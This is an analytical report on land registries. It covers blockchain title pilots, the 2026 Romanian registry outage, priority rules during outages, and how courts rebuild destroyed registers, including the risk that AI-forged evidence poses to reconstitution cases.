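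Lantmäteriet's *The Land Registry in the blockchain* (2017) describes the second version. The buyer and seller use an app to sign, while the agent and the banks use a professional version. The blockchain stores the content of the contract and hashes of the documents, and each party keeps the actual documents. Lantmäteriet checks the result before it updates its own database. The buyer would have a pending title on the register within days, so the seller could not sell the house again. The mortgage deeds would pass to the buyer's bank only if the title passed to the buyer.

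The project chose not to use tokens, and its blockchain entries had no legal force of their own. It also faced legal uncertainty about when a digital signature on a property contract becomes valid. In May 2018, Lantmäteriet was still examining the case for electronic transfer documents in a report to the government, *Fastighetsöverlåtelser i en digital tid*.

Accounts of the outcome differ. A 2018 case study by the research project Blockchange reported that Lantmäteriet had begun small-scale official use by July 2017. But according to Proskurovska (2023), in *Re-inventing housing finance with blockchain*, the experiment never got past proof of concept, despite a successful test in 2018. The later account is more reliable on this point because it draws on 24 interviews conducted between 2019 and 2022, including some with project members and Lantmäteriet staff.

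The banks instead adopted Tambur, a platform that connects them with estate agents but doesn't use a blockchain. Proskurovska attributes this partly to industry resistance, because the state's system would have given officials earlier access to sales data and disadvantaged intermediaries, mainly brokers. Proskurovska's 2023 thesis, *Geographies of property(zation) infrastructure*, adds that faster trading could have made house prices harder to control, and that homeowners and the state would have been most exposed to a crash.

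The technology therefore did not fail. One chapter of the 2017 report was titled "The blockchain is the only solution", but Tambur shows that the industry could connect the parties to a sale without one. The blockchain system would also have left out most home sales. Swedes buy about 50,000 houses and 100,000 apartments a year, and housing associations, not Lantmäteriet, record most apartment transfers.

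### Deeds in Chicago and New Jersey

The Recorder of Deeds for Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, took part in a volunteer pilot that ended in 2017. Other participants included a law firm and a property startup called velox.RE. According to GBA's *Pilot Program-Real Estate Title Transfer on Blockchain* (2018), a blockchain association's summary, the participants asked whether someone could legally transfer property on the Bitcoin blockchain and record the transfer with the county without special permission.

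According to The Title Report, a trade publication, the recorder's final report concluded that blockchain might not be ideal for property transactions but that an office could use parts of it to improve record-keeping. The county then worked with its existing supplier, Conduent, on "digital property abstracts" that combined information from several government offices, according to GCN (2018). The recorder's office closed in December 2020, when the county clerk took over its work.

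John Mirkovic, the deputy recorder, was more enthusiastic than the report. He told Government Technology that blockchain could cut out people whose work has value only because the present system is broken, and the magazine gave title insurance as an example. But American title insurers also compensate policyholders when a forged deed surfaces later, which a blockchain does not do.

The largest American project began in May 2025, when the clerk of Bergen County, New Jersey, signed a five-year contract with the company Balcony. Balcony (2025) announced that it would put 370,000 deeds, for property worth about $240 billion, on the Avalanche blockchain. According to *Setting the Example*, an article on Deeds.com, the office first tried the system on a limited number of deeds and will pay $100,000 a year, or about $1.35 per deed over the whole contract.

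According to the same article, the rightful owner receives a private key representing the right to transfer the property. But under New Jersey law, ownership passes by deed, and recording the deed with the county protects the buyer against later claims. A county clerk's supplier cannot change this by issuing a key. Unless the law changes, the blockchain entry is a copy or proof of the deed, even if the company calls it a token.

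By July 2026 Balcony's platform, Keystone, covered more than 600,000 parcels worth $400 billion, according to *Balcony Amasses County Partnerships of $400B in Property Value* (Russo, 2026). These figures measure the land in the counties that have signed up, not the number of deeds on a blockchain. In 2025 the company described itself as a leader in "blockchain-based land record management", but when it announced contracts with five more Kentucky counties, it called itself a provider of "property data infrastructure" (Balcony, 2026). A good ordinary database would also provide many of the promised benefits, such as a searchable history of each property.

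### Plans for tokens in 2026

Georgia may move beyond timestamps, but it is still far from having a blockchain register that courts and banks can use. In December 2025 its justice ministry signed a memorandum with Hedera, a public blockchain network, and set up a working group on transferring registry data to it, according to the National Agency of Public Registry's *A new concept for transferring data to the blockchain network* (2025). In May 2026 a deputy minister presented the agency's research paper on property tokens at a World Bank conference, according to the agency's *The Deputy Minister of Justice presented an innovative vision* (2026).

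Dubai's government has gone further and is already using property tokens on the XRP blockchain, according to Al Bayan's *دبي ترسخ ريادتها في البلوكتشين وترميز العقارات عالمياً* (2026). The city's plans include fractional ownership, which lets several investors each buy a small share of a property. That is a different aim from protecting the register against forgery or deletion.

In October 2026 Hanoi's city government approved a plan to test blockchain for managing land files, as reported in Kinh Tế Đô Thị's *Hà Nội thử nghiệm blockchain trong quản lý hồ sơ đất đai*. The trial could cover changes to the register, land use, or compensation for people who have to move.

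### What the copies protect

The best argument for using a blockchain against an attack like Romania's is that no single administrator can delete every copy. A blockchain keeps the earlier blocks on every computer, unlike ordinary replication, which copies deletions too. If banks and universities hold copies on their own systems, an intruder with the registry's passwords can't reach those copies.

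However, this only helps if the copies contain the records, not just their hashes. The Swedish design would have done better because each party kept its own documents, though staff would still have had to collect them. A blockchain would also not have kept Romania's registry open, because the attacker disabled the programs that staff used to search and update the records. An offline copy gives similar protection against deletion without requiring banks to run servers.

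Public verification is another benefit, because a bank can check a deed without trusting the registry's staff. This matters more in countries where people distrust the registry. *Blockchain land registry best practices* (Bratcher and Sullivan, 2021) cites the economist Hernando de Soto's estimate that the world's poor own $20 trillion of property that they cannot borrow against because it is improperly titled. It presents blockchain as a way to improve land administration in those countries.

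Even with a blockchain, someone has to decide who owns each plot before recording it. Developing Economics' *Land, property, technology* (2021) notes that digitising paper registers often reveals the need for mediators with local knowledge, and predicts that intermediaries will remain important afterwards. A corrupt official who can't change an old entry may still be able to register the wrong person when a plot is first recorded.

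### Where the case weakens

A transparency log with independent witnesses, or a hash printed in a newspaper, also reveals silent alteration. The Swedish report claimed that hashing with a blockchain was the only known way to show that a file had not changed, but Haber and Stornetta had described linked timestamps in 1991. With a public blockchain, the registry doesn't have to recruit witnesses, and the chain's history is very hard to rewrite. For a registry that only wants to publish one hash a day, that may be a good reason to use Bitcoin as well as a newspaper, but not to rebuild the register around it.

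None of these methods checks whether a seller is genuine. According to the Swedish report, the only way to steal a property under its design would be to start a sale with stolen or forged identification. Seller-impersonation fraud already works this way. *The Cambodian delegation was introduced to the innovative projects and reforms* (2026), from Georgia's registry, describes an online service called Smart Contract that uses AI to identify the parties while a registry operator runs the session. An impostor who deceived both the AI and the operator would still get a false entry.

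If tokens are the title, owners also risk losing their private keys or having them stolen. According to the Swedish report, most consumers probably could not store a key safely for years. England and Wales have 27 million titles, so if owners lost the keys to one in a thousand each year, 27,000 properties would become impossible to sell without official help, or more than 100 every working day. Some owners would also die without telling their heirs where the key is. A thief who copied a key could transfer the property without forging anything.

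The economist Benito Arruñada makes the more basic objection that a sale can affect people who are not party to it, such as a lender, a spouse or a neighbour with a right of way. Registrars look for these conflicting rights before they record a transfer. Arruñada writes in *The Limits of Blockchain in Property* that, without registrars, everyone would have to grant or refuse consent to any transaction that might affect their rights. Most people would rather leave that work to a trusted office. In *Blockchain’s Struggle to Deliver Impersonal Exchange* (2017), he therefore expects that blockchain systems will still need specialists and the state. Without them, a buyer gets a claim against the seller instead of a right to the land that binds everyone.

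Supporters can reply that a program could require the lender's signature before any sale, much as the Swedish design tied the mortgage deeds to the title. This would protect rights already on the blockchain, but not the unrecorded rights of a spouse or neighbour. In *Smart Contracts Blockchain and Land Registry*, a paper for the European registrars' association, Mendez (2018) was wary of the industry's "intense promotional efforts", but the association's members have their own jobs to defend.

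A registry that uses a public blockchain does not control upgrades to it. Most public blockchains use 256-bit elliptic curves for signatures, and some experts suspect that the undisclosed weaknesses announced in December 2026 are in these curves. If they are right, hashes already anchored in Bitcoin would remain good evidence, because they depend on hash functions. But anyone who could calculate an owner's private key could take their token, and with it the house. To prevent this, the network's developers and operators would have to agree on a new signature method, and every owner would then have to move their token to a new key before an attacker took it.

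### A court voids a forged transfer

Suppose a forger poses as Maria and sells her house to Daniel, who suspects nothing and takes out a bank mortgage to buy it. Maria sues, and the court declares the transfer void and orders the registry to restore her name and remove the mortgage. Not every country's law would let her win, but where she can, someone must be able to carry out the order.

With anchored hashes, the registrar simply corrects the database and logs the change with the court case number, and the next hash on the blockchain covers the corrected entry. Miners don't have to approve the correction and can't block it. The older hashes still prove that Daniel was the registered owner between two dates, which may help the court decide who should compensate whom.

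On a shared blockchain, the answer depends on the rules for adding entries. Suppose the registry, three banks and an estate agents' association run it, and each new entry needs three of their five signatures, so the registry has to persuade two others to sign. Daniel's bank has a reason to delay because it is about to lose its mortgage, and the other banks may worry about the precedent. The founding agreement should therefore either let the registry carry out court orders alone or require the others to sign the resulting entries. The Swedish design would have avoided most of this problem, because Lantmäteriet kept its own database and could have corrected it directly.

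If the token is the title, Daniel's key controls the house. The court can order him to transfer the token to Maria, and that is enough if he obeys. But if he has lost the key or disappeared, nobody else, including the miners, can sign the transfer for him. If he has sold the token, the court needs the new holder to cooperate, and that person may live abroad.

The registry can prepare for this by building an override into the program before it issues any tokens. It could then cancel Daniel's token and issue a new one to Maria. However, an intruder who stole the override key could reassign every house in the country. Giving five officials a key each and requiring any three of them to act together would make theft harder, and the override would still work if two keys were lost. But owners would have to trust those officials, and one of the main arguments for tokens was that owners would not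 need to trust officials.

Without an override, the network's users could agree to change the record. Users of Ethereum, another public blockchain, did this in 2016 after a thief exploited a flaw in an investment fund's program. Most adopted new software that returned the money, but a minority kept the original version, and both blockchains still exist. If a land register split in this way, one token would give the house to Maria and another would give it to Daniel. Users of a worldwide network are also unlikely to coordinate such a change for one house.

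A court could instead declare Daniel's token worthless and have the registry record Maria as the owner in an ordinary database. This would not require anyone on the blockchain to cooperate. But every future buyer would then have to check that database before paying for a token, and the database would be the real land register.

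## Buying, selling and borrowing while the register is down

Romania's property records survived the attack of July 2026, but for four weeks hardly anyone could sell or mortgage a home. Romanian law requires a document from the register for each sale, so the market stopped when the registry's software stopped working. Parliament and the registry improvised emergency rules over the following weeks. The hardest rule to get right is the one that decides whose claim takes priority when the register reopens.

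### How a missing extract stopped sales

Before preparing a property sale, a Romanian notary must request an extract from the land register, which shows the owner and any mortgages. Ispas and colleagues trace this duty to Law 7/1996, which makes it an administrative offence to draw up a transfer without the extract. A sale is valid only if it is notarised. When the registry stopped issuing extracts on 14 July, notaries stopped notarising sales, and buyers and sellers could not transfer property by signing a contract without a notary.

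The same chain blocked mortgages, gifts, property swaps and many divisions of property between spouses. Heirs could not get inheritance certificates for registered property, and creditors could not complete forced sales.

Schoenherr's *Romania* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, explains that builders need an up-to-date extract to apply for a building permit, and that existing permits and planning certificates continued to expire during the outage. An investor could lose a permit because the state could not supply the document needed to extend it. Developers of solar and wind farms also risked missing deadlines in their grid connection agreements and losing the capacity reserved for them.

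The outage came as the housing market was recovering. According to Agerpres' *Cadastre blockage comes at a time of recovery of the residential market* (2026), apartment sales had fallen 16.6% in the first quarter compared with a year earlier, then risen for three months in a row.

### What people could still sign

Leases and powers of attorney do not require an extract, so people could still sign them. For example, a buyer living abroad could authorise a relative to complete the purchase later. Parties could also amend existing contracts, as long as the changes did not transfer or create a right in the property.

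Buyers and sellers could also still sign most private preliminary contracts, in which they promise to complete a sale later. The main exception was contracts for homes still under construction, because a 2025 law to protect buyers of these homes requires a notarised preliminary contract and an extract.

A preliminary contract fixes the price, but during the outage a buyer could not check the seller's ownership before paying a deposit. A dishonest owner could promise one flat to three buyers and collect three deposits. An impostor could show an old or forged extract, which is easy to pass off as valid when nobody can compare it with the register. Buyers could protect themselves by having a notary hold the deposit until the register reopened.

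Romania's notaries tried to calm owners by pointing out that a cyberattack does not affect the original deeds. The notary who draws up a deed permanently keeps the single original on paper and sends the land registry only a duplicate. The original is good evidence of what an owner bought and from whom. But a deed from 2015 does not show whether the owner has since mortgaged or sold the property, so it could not replace the missing extract.

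### The tax deadline and other emergency measures

The most urgent deadline was for the reduced rate of value added tax on new homes. Buyers who had signed a preliminary contract before 1 August 2025 could pay 9% instead of 21% if they completed the purchase by 31 July 2026. The reduced rate covered homes of up to 120 square metres that cost no more than 600,000 lei before tax, so a buyer who missed the deadline could pay up to 72,000 lei more.

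PACT, an employers' group for accountants and tax advisers, asked on 17 July for the deadline to be extended by a year, or at least until the end of December (*Notă de sinteză privind necesitatea prorogării termenului de aplicare a cotei reduse*, 2026). Parliament extended it by two months, to 30 September. The Senate passed the bill almost unanimously on 27 July (StartupCafe, *Prelungirea termenului pentru locuințele cu TVA de 9%*, 2026), and the Chamber of Deputies approved it two days later (Agerpres, *Camera Deputaților/Prelungirea termenului de finalizare a cumpărării locuințelor cu TVA 9%*, 2026). President Nicușor Dan announced on 4 August that he had signed it (Teșcan, *Nicuşor Dan a promulgat legile pentru reducerea preţului carburanţilor şi prelungirea TVA*, 2026), and it took effect on 7 August as Law 161/2026.

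Buyers had lost 18 days in July, but notaries could request extracts again from 12 August, which left buyers 50 days to complete. That was generous for a buyer whose flat was ready, but tighter for someone buying in a new block, because the registry first had to open a separate page for each flat and those applications joined a long queue. The bill also provided for a refund to buyers who completed after 31 July but before the law took effect. This probably helped few people, because notaries could complete hardly any sales that week.

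The agency that finances rural investment postponed its funding rounds for young farmers and small farms until September. In a green energy round that was already open, it let applicants enter "0" for the missing land data and upload a sworn statement in place of the extract, but they had to supply the real documents later in the assessment. An applicant who lied about owning a field could therefore enter the round, but staff would catch the lie before paying out if they checked the later documents. Schoenherr proposed a similar procedure for building permits.

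### Force majeure and claims against the state

A seller who had promised to complete a sale by 31 July could be in breach of contract through no fault of their own. Romanian law excuses a party for force majeure, an event that is external, unforeseeable, insurmountable and unavoidable. Both law firms think the outage qualifies for buyers, sellers and banks. Schoenherr considers unforeseeability the weakest point, because attacks on Romanian public institutions are no longer new. It also cites two German fuel companies, Oiltanking and Mabanaft, that declared force majeure after a cyberattack in 2022.

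Force majeure excuses the delay but does not set a new date. The Civil Code suspends a temporarily impossible obligation for a "reasonable period", and a court may later disagree with the parties about its length. Both firms therefore advised clients to sign an amendment with a new deadline. A party who relies on the outage must also notify the other side within a reasonable time or risk paying damages. A buyer could not ask a court for a judgment to replace the missing contract, because that remedy requires an unjustified refusal by the seller.

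Private parties cannot extend a building permit by agreement. During the Covid emergency of 2020, a presidential decree automatically extended the validity of documents issued by public authorities, and Schoenherr wanted parliament to do the same. The tax law dealt with only one of the affected deadlines.

People who lost money could try to sue the state. In Romania, the official findings about known flaws and earlier warnings give claimants unusually useful evidence, and the warnings make it harder for the registry to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. But each claimant would still have to prove that the outage caused the loss, and a bank might have refused a loan even if the register had been working. Schoenherr doubts that energy developers could realistically recover losses of millions of euros from the registry or the attacker. Kinstellar had similar doubts about claims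 in Slovakia, where most victims would have to sue individually because class actions exist only for consumer disputes.

### Closed offices in Slovakia, delayed entries in Ukraine

Slovakia closed all its land registry offices in January 2025. Staff suspended pending cases and accepted no new applications, even on paper, so neither forgers nor honest creditors could file anything.

The December 2024 attack in Ukraine made it impossible to buy or sell property or take a long lease on it, and most deals went on hold, according to Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine* (2025). The property register resumed on 20 January, but notaries and state registrars still had to wait for access while the ministry updated the data.

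According to Ukrinform's *Ukraine's Justice Ministry restores first three registers after Russian cyberattack*, the ministry announced that notaries could do some other work offline and record it within five business days of the restart. This covered powers of attorney, inheritances and special notarial forms, so it is not a precedent for selling houses offline. Even this work carried a risk, because a notary without access to the register could not see that an owner had cancelled a power of attorney. The former agent could have gone on using it until the register was back and up to date.

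### Whose claim ranks first

Suppose a country lets sales continue while its land register is down from 1 to 28 June. Elena sells her house to Victor for €200,000 on 8 June, and his lawyer posts an application to register the sale. Elena also owes €60,000 to a builder, who has won a court judgment against her. At 15:00 on 9 June, the builder hands in an application for a charge on the house, which is a right to be paid from its value. Victor's letter arrives at 10:00 on 10 June. When the register reopens on 29 June, Victor's lawyer files again online within an hour, but staff don't process the builder's paper form until the next day.

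| Rule | Whose claim ranks first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Order of electronic entry after reopening | Victor's | Victor owns the house free of the charge, and the builder has to pursue Elena for the money |
| Paper journal, in order of receipt | The builder's | Victor gets the house with a €60,000 charge on it |
| Frozen priority | Neither, unless one of them had reserved a place before 1 June | Both have to apply again on 29 June |
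| Provisional entries | The builder's, if the registry follows the order of receipt | Both claims appear as unconfirmed until staff have checked the documents |

Ranking applications by the order in which they are typed into the system is unfair because it rewards whoever has faster access. On the day Romania's register restarted, registry staff entered 12,887 applications and notaries entered 11,808 of their own (Mares, 2026, *Aplicația e-Terra a fost repornită. Cadastrul își reia activitatea după atacul cibernetic*). If that rule had applied, an application posted in July could have lost priority to one filed that afternoon.

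ANCPI, the Romanian land registry agency, used a paper journal. Its offices recorded the exact date and time at which each application arrived at the counter, by post or by courier, and staff had to preserve that order when they entered the applications in e-Terra. The agency applied the same rule to deeds that notaries had completed before the attack but had not been able to register. It also extended unexpired extracts by the number of days lost. An extract for a sale is normally valid for ten working days, during which the registrar makes no competing entry, so the extension preserved this protection for buyers whose notaries already had one.

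These decisions answered the questions that Ispas and colleagues had raised about unregistered deeds and unexpired extracts. Buyers would have been safer if ANCPI had published the rules before the attack. A buyer like Victor would then have known to leave the money with a lawyer until the register reopened and the builder's claim became known.

### What each rule offers a forger

Freezing priority gives a forger the least opportunity, because no application gains a place in the order of priority during the outage. But it puts honest creditors at risk, since a debtor has four weeks to find a buyer and move the money. Treating all claims from the outage as equal would not solve this. Two lenders could share the proceeds of a house in proportion to their loans, but a sale and a charge cannot rank equally, because the charge either binds the buyer or it doesn't.

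A paper journal depends on the honesty of the clerk who writes the times. If Victor bribed the clerk to record his letter at 14:00 on 9 June, an hour before the builder arrived, he would save €60,000. Numbered pages and signed receipts make it harder to insert an entry later. Each office could also send a photograph of the day's pages to the notaries' chamber every evening, or publish a hash of the photograph. The clerk could still lie about the time of an application within a day, but could not add one to an earlier day's pages.

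Romania's rule for deeds completed before the attack has a similar weakness, because the date comes from the notary, not the registry's clock. In late July, a debtor could get ahead of a creditor by asking a dishonest notary to date a sale 13 July. ANCPI has a good way to check, however, because the notary needed to request an extract for any genuine sale, and that request should appear in the agency's own records from before the attack. Staff could reject or investigate any deed without a matching request.

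Provisional entries let everyone see both claims. But a forger who knows that an owner wants to sell quickly might invent a debt and offer to withdraw the claim for a payment. The registry could limit this by deleting a provisional entry unless the claimant proves it within, say, 30 days. Banks would also have to treat the entry as a warning and not as security for a loan. The method works only once staff can use the database again, so it cannot replace a paper journal during the outage. A registry would do best to use both, the journal to settle the order of claims and provisional entries to give staff time to check the documents.

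That time is scarce after a long outage. Romania had about 94,000 applications pending when the attack happened. Molnar (2026) reported in *ANCPI* that the offices registered more than 205,000 others in the first seven days after the restart. According to Curierul Național's *Aplicația e-Terra funcționează* (2026), staff resolved about 100,000 between 11 and 17 August. The queue had therefore probably grown to around 200,000. Simple requests for extracts made up 30% of the applications on 14 August. Some scanned documents were also temporarily unavailable while the agency moved them to the government's cloud, so staff could not always compare a new deed with an old one.

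A patient forger would file during those weeks, when caseworkers are under pressure to hurry. A registry could process extracts first and take more time over sales of vacant or unmortgaged property. Owners could help by checking their own entries, but in Romania they had to wait for the public online service for ordering extracts to return. Curierul Național's *Platforma MyEterra, prin intermediul căreia se pot obține extrasele de carte funciară* (2026) reported its return only on 7 December.

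## Rebuilding a destroyed register in law

Romania's land registry could reopen with its old entries because the property database had survived. If a register and all its copies are gone, officials or judges have to recreate the entries from whatever evidence people still hold, a procedure lawyers call reconstitution. It has helped cities recover from fires and wars, but it also gives forgers a chance to get the state to register a title that never existed.

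### How reconstitution works

An official first declares which records are lost. Reconstitution allows weaker evidence than ordinary registration, so a forger gains if a surviving title is treated as lost. Registry staff should therefore list the surviving records and publish the list before they accept any claims.

The law then lists the evidence it accepts, usually in order of preference. Official copies made before the loss tend to rank near the top and private papers near the bottom. Each claimant files a petition with the best evidence they have.

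The court or the claimant then gives public notice of the petition by announcing it in a newspaper, posting it on the land or at the town hall, and writing to known neighbours, lenders and occupants. Anyone who disagrees has weeks or months to object.

A judge or registrar then decides whether the evidence is good enough, even if nobody has objected. Court hearings allow witnesses to be questioned but are slow. An administrative order is quicker, which helps when a fire has destroyed thousands of ordinary titles.

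The hardest question is whether the decision should bind people who had a right but never appeared, perhaps because they lived abroad or had died and their heirs knew nothing. If it does, they can lose land without a hearing, but otherwise no buyer can rely on the rebuilt register.

### Paris, 1871

French law required two originals of every civil register, one for the town hall and one for the court. In May 1871, during the Commune uprising, fires burned both sets of Paris registers up to 1859, according to *Paris : actes reconstitués de l'état civil*, by the genealogy company Filae. The city hall and the law courts were less than a kilometre apart.

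A commission worked on the reconstitution from 1872 to 1897, using church registers, notaries' files and certificates that families had kept. It rebuilt more than two million of the roughly eight million entries. The governing law dated from 12 February 1872, and a French Senate committee was still considering changes to it 21 years later.

Some of the surviving evidence existed by luck. Before the fire, someone had copied entries about artists and craftsmen onto 66,080 slips for historical research. Those slips became as good as originals because whoever made them had no later dispute in mind.

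People whose entries were never rebuilt could still prove a birth or marriage in other ways. Under article 46 of the Civil Code, notarial documents can replace civil records lost in a disaster or war. *Article 1119 of the French General Tax Code* (French Business Law) exempts these documents from registration duty until the registers are rebuilt.

Paris lost both buildings that held its civil registers, but the same two-copy rule worked in Caen. Bombing in June and July 1944 destroyed Caen's city hall and the registers inside. The court's duplicates survived, and the city used them to rebuild its own set, according to the Ville de Caen's *Registres d'Etat civil*.

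### San Francisco, 1906

The earthquake and fire of April 1906 destroyed most of San Francisco's land records. California used deeds recording, so owners lost the chain of documents behind their titles.

Two months later the state passed the McEnerney Act, named after the lawyer who drafted it. The act let a court declare who currently owned a piece of land, instead of trying to recreate each lost deed. The court's judgment bound everyone in the world.

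Only someone in "actual and peaceable possession" of the land, in person or through a tenant, could bring such a case. The claimant had to state under oath how they had obtained the land and name anyone else they knew to have a claim. Those people received the court papers individually. Everyone else had only a newspaper notice, printed weekly for two months, and a copy posted on the land. They had three months from the first notice to respond. The judge had to hear evidence even if nobody responded.

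The American Land Company claimed land that a man named Zeiss had won under the Act. It argued that a judgment given without personal notice had taken its property without due process. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Act in *American Land Co. v. Zeiss* (1911). It reasoned that a state must be able to settle titles after such a disaster, and that it could never do so if one unknown claimant could undo a judgment. The court also held that owners could be expected to keep some watch on their land.

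That reasoning is weaker for people the claimant could easily have found. In a 1950 case about a trust fund, the same court held that a newspaper notice is not enough for people whose addresses are known. A modern version of the Act would have to require more effort to reach them.

The possession rule made fraud difficult because an impostor had to occupy the land openly while a notice was posted on it. It protected vacant plots least, because nobody was there to read the notice or object when a stranger fenced the land.

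### Kosovo, 1999

Serbian authorities took many of Kosovo's cadastral books with them when they withdrew in June 1999. *The Rebuilding of the Cadastre in Kosovo* (Valstad, Haugholt and Llabjani, 2002) describes a cadastre "left with big holes" and a three-year programme to rebuild it, which the UN and three donor countries agreed on.

Meanwhile, special bodies dealt with disputes in Kosovo. A UN-run housing directorate and its claims commission received about 29,000 claims to homes. From 2006 a second agency took more than 42,000 further claims, mostly to farmland. Many occupants had moved in after the owners fled, so these bodies could not rely on possession as readily as San Francisco had, because the occupant might not be the owner.

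In 2011 Kosovo and Serbia reached an agreement, *Cadastral records*, on how to use the removed records. The EU's special representative would receive scans of all the originals. A technical agency chosen by the EU would compare the private-property records with the rebuilt cadastre, and experts from both sides would supervise the work. Any mismatch would go to an adjudication body in Kosovo for a final decision.

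Kosovo set up an agency for the comparison, and a World Bank (2018) project document lists it among the bodies due to carry out a land project. But the agreement remains unimplemented, according to Dialogue Info's *Cadastral Records*. One reason is that the originals would call into question many decisions taken since 1999, a period in which people occupied or transferred a lot of public property. Serbia feared that Kosovo Serbs would have no say in the decisions.

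Each side therefore has something to gain from the missing records. An article carried by UNMIK, the UN mission in Kosovo, quotes a Serbian speaker, Radomirovic, who saw no reason to return them and called the Kosovo cadastre "based on forgeries". That claim is partisan, but false papers were a real problem. *Corruption in land administration/land management in Kosovo* (2008), from the anti-corruption research centre U4, reported manipulated sale contracts and an incomplete property register, partly because of the missing records.

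Returning the originals would not settle every question of ownership. The Government of Kosovo (2022) lists two older problems in its property strategy: families often never registered an inheritance, and people bought land under verbal or unrecorded contracts. A perfect scan of a 1998 page may therefore show an owner who had died in 1970 or sold the land in 1992.

### The Philippine rules

The Philippines has the most detailed law of the four, and the most experience of its abuse. Under its Torrens system of title registration, the registry keeps the original certificate of title and the owner receives an official duplicate.

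After the Second World War had destroyed many registry files, Congress passed *Republic Act No. 26* (1946). For an ordinary title that has changed hands, the law ranks the sources as follows:

1. the owner's duplicate
2. a duplicate issued to a co-owner, lender or tenant
3. a certified copy that the registry issued earlier
4. the registered deed that led to the lost title
5. a registered mortgage or lease that describes the property
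6. any other document the court considers sufficient

With either of the first two sources, the owner could apply directly to the registrar. The others require a court case. The petitioner must name the occupants, the neighbours and everyone else with an interest, and the court notifies them by post. It also publishes the notice twice in the government gazette and displays it at the provincial and municipal buildings at least 30 days before the hearing. In one case that reached the Supreme Court of the Philippines, the second gazette notice was dated 15 July 1996, 31 days before the hearing.

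The judge must find that the title was in force when it was lost and that the boundaries are substantially the same as those in the lost title. A title that the registrar rebuilds without a court carries a warning that it does not affect rights noted on the lost original. If nobody claims such a right within two years, the owner can have the warning removed. If the original turns up, it prevails over the rebuilt one.

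A 1978 decree had left the courts as the only way to rebuild lost titles. After a fire at Quezon City Hall destroyed a large number of titles on 11 June 1988, Congress reopened the administrative route in *Republic Act No. 6732* (1989). The registrar may use it only if a disaster has destroyed at least 10% of an office's titles, and no fewer than 500.

To prevent a repetition, the 1989 law also requires the land authority to publish a sworn inventory after a loss and to make at least three image copies of each rebuilt title, kept in three different places. The owner must swear that the duplicate shows no deliberate alterations, that the title is not in dispute and that the property tax has been paid. A fraudster faces two to five years in prison, and an official who knowingly helps faces five to ten.

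Someone unjustly kept out of the proceedings can ask a court to reopen them, but must do so within 60 days of learning of the decision and within six months of its being issued. An owner working abroad could easily miss the six-month limit. A title obtained by fraud is void against the fraudster and anyone who knew of the fraud, but the law does not expressly make it void against an innocent buyer.

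### Titles that may never have existed

The safeguards have not stopped forgers. The Supreme Court of the Philippines has told judges to proceed with "extreme caution" because people have often misused reconstitution to take land from its owners. Some owners found that the registry had cancelled their certificates and replaced them with rebuilt titles in other people's names.

The longest dispute from the Quezon City fire concerned a single lot of about 34 hectares. The Manotok family applied to have their title rebuilt in 1990 and received a new certificate in 1991. In 1996, eight years after the fire, the Barque family applied to rebuild a different title to the same lot. According to a *Separate Concurring Opinion* by Justice Carpio, they supported the application with an owner's duplicate. They also filed tax papers and a survey plan, which a land official rejected as spurious.

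The Court of Appeals ordered the Manotoks' title cancelled and the Barques' reconstituted, and in 2005 a panel of the Supreme Court agreed. The full court set that decision aside in 2008, and in 2010 it declared both families' titles void and held that the land belonged to the government. The administrative procedure was supposed to save time, but by then it had led to two decades of uncertainty.

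In another case, an owner applied in 1991 to rebuild a title lost in the same fire. Objectors told the Supreme Court of the Philippines that the neighbours had received no actual notice and that other titles already covered the land, and the court annulled the reconstitution. The court also recounts a case that began long before the fire, in which a judge in 1978 ordered a registrar to rebuild a certificate from an old decree and a survey plan and to give it a number "which will not conflict with other titles". If a registrar has to invent a number for a supposedly lost title, the registrar has good reason to ask whether the title ever existed.

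The courts responded by treating the statute's requirements as conditions of their power to act. If the petitioner fails to notify an occupant or neighbour, the judge has no jurisdiction and the order is void, even if the documents look good. A judge also cannot rebuild a title to land that another valid title already covers, or replace a certificate that was never lost. Anyone who wants to challenge an existing title must bring a separate case. The sixth category, "any other document", covers only papers similar to those in the first five, so a tax declaration alone is not enough.

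These rules are sensible, but they work mostly after the event and can penalise honest people. A widow whose lawyer left out one neighbour, for example, has to start again. Published judgments overstate the share of fraud because they leave out the thousands of rebuilt titles that no one disputes. They do show that, in the decades before generative AI, a determined forger needed only a few plausible papers and a missing original.

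### What cheap forgery does to the evidence

AI makes it easier to forge the supporting papers for a reconstitution case, as it does in seller-impersonation fraud. It can generate thirty years of tax receipts with the right letterhead for each decade, a faded photograph of a family in front of the house, and matching statements for several witnesses.

The effect on a judge can be put in numbers. The strength of a piece of evidence is the ratio

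L = P(document | true claim) / P(document | false claim)

which compares how often true and false claimants can produce it. Suppose 90% of true owners can show a convincing old tax receipt but only 10% of false claimants can. Then L is 9, and a judge who at first considered a claim as likely to be true as false should now put the chance at 90%. If cheap software lets 90% of false claimants produce an equally convincing receipt, L falls to 1 and the chance stays at 50%. Honest owners still have the same genuine receipts, but the receipts no longer help them.

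Adding more papers of the same kind doesn't solve this. Thirty receipts from one forger are no more independent than one.

Suppose banks find a copy of the title in a mortgage file from before the loss for 40% of true owners and 1% of false claimants. If a bank finds a copy, L is 40, and the chance that the claim is true rises from 50% to almost 98%. If it finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 38%, because many true owners never had a mortgage. A court can therefore give great weight to such a copy without rejecting everyone who lacks one.

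### Evidence that is hard to fake afterwards

The best question to ask about each document is where it was the day before the register was lost. The table ranks the main kinds of evidence by how hard they are to fake after the loss.

| Evidence | What a forger would have to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of an entry that matches a hash published before the loss | Find a different record with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do | Proves only what the register contained, including any false entry |
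| Copy held by a court, archive, bank or tax office since before the loss | Bribe an employee or break into that institution | Many owners have none, and the copy may be out of date |
| Long, open occupation of the land | Live there for years, or recruit the neighbours | Misleading for vacant land and for owners who fled |
| Owner's official duplicate on the original paper | Obtain old paper, ink and seals that pass a laboratory test | The forger supplies it, and a scan removes most of the physical evidence |
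| Witnesses questioned in person | Coach or bribe them | Memories fade, and few witnesses remain after decades |
| Scans, receipts and photographs from the claimant | Use an image generator | Very little stands in the forger's way |

The Philippine law ranks the owner's duplicate first as evidence and gives it the easiest procedure. That was reasonable when the duplicate was a sealed official form that few people could copy. But the claimant controls the duplicate, so the cases that are examined least depend on evidence from the claimant. A safer rule would allow the administrative route only if a copy from an independent institution confirms the duplicate, and would send other cases to court, where an expert can examine the paper.

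The registry should also request those copies itself. A clerk who contacts the bank directly does not have to decide whether a letter delivered by a claimant is genuine.

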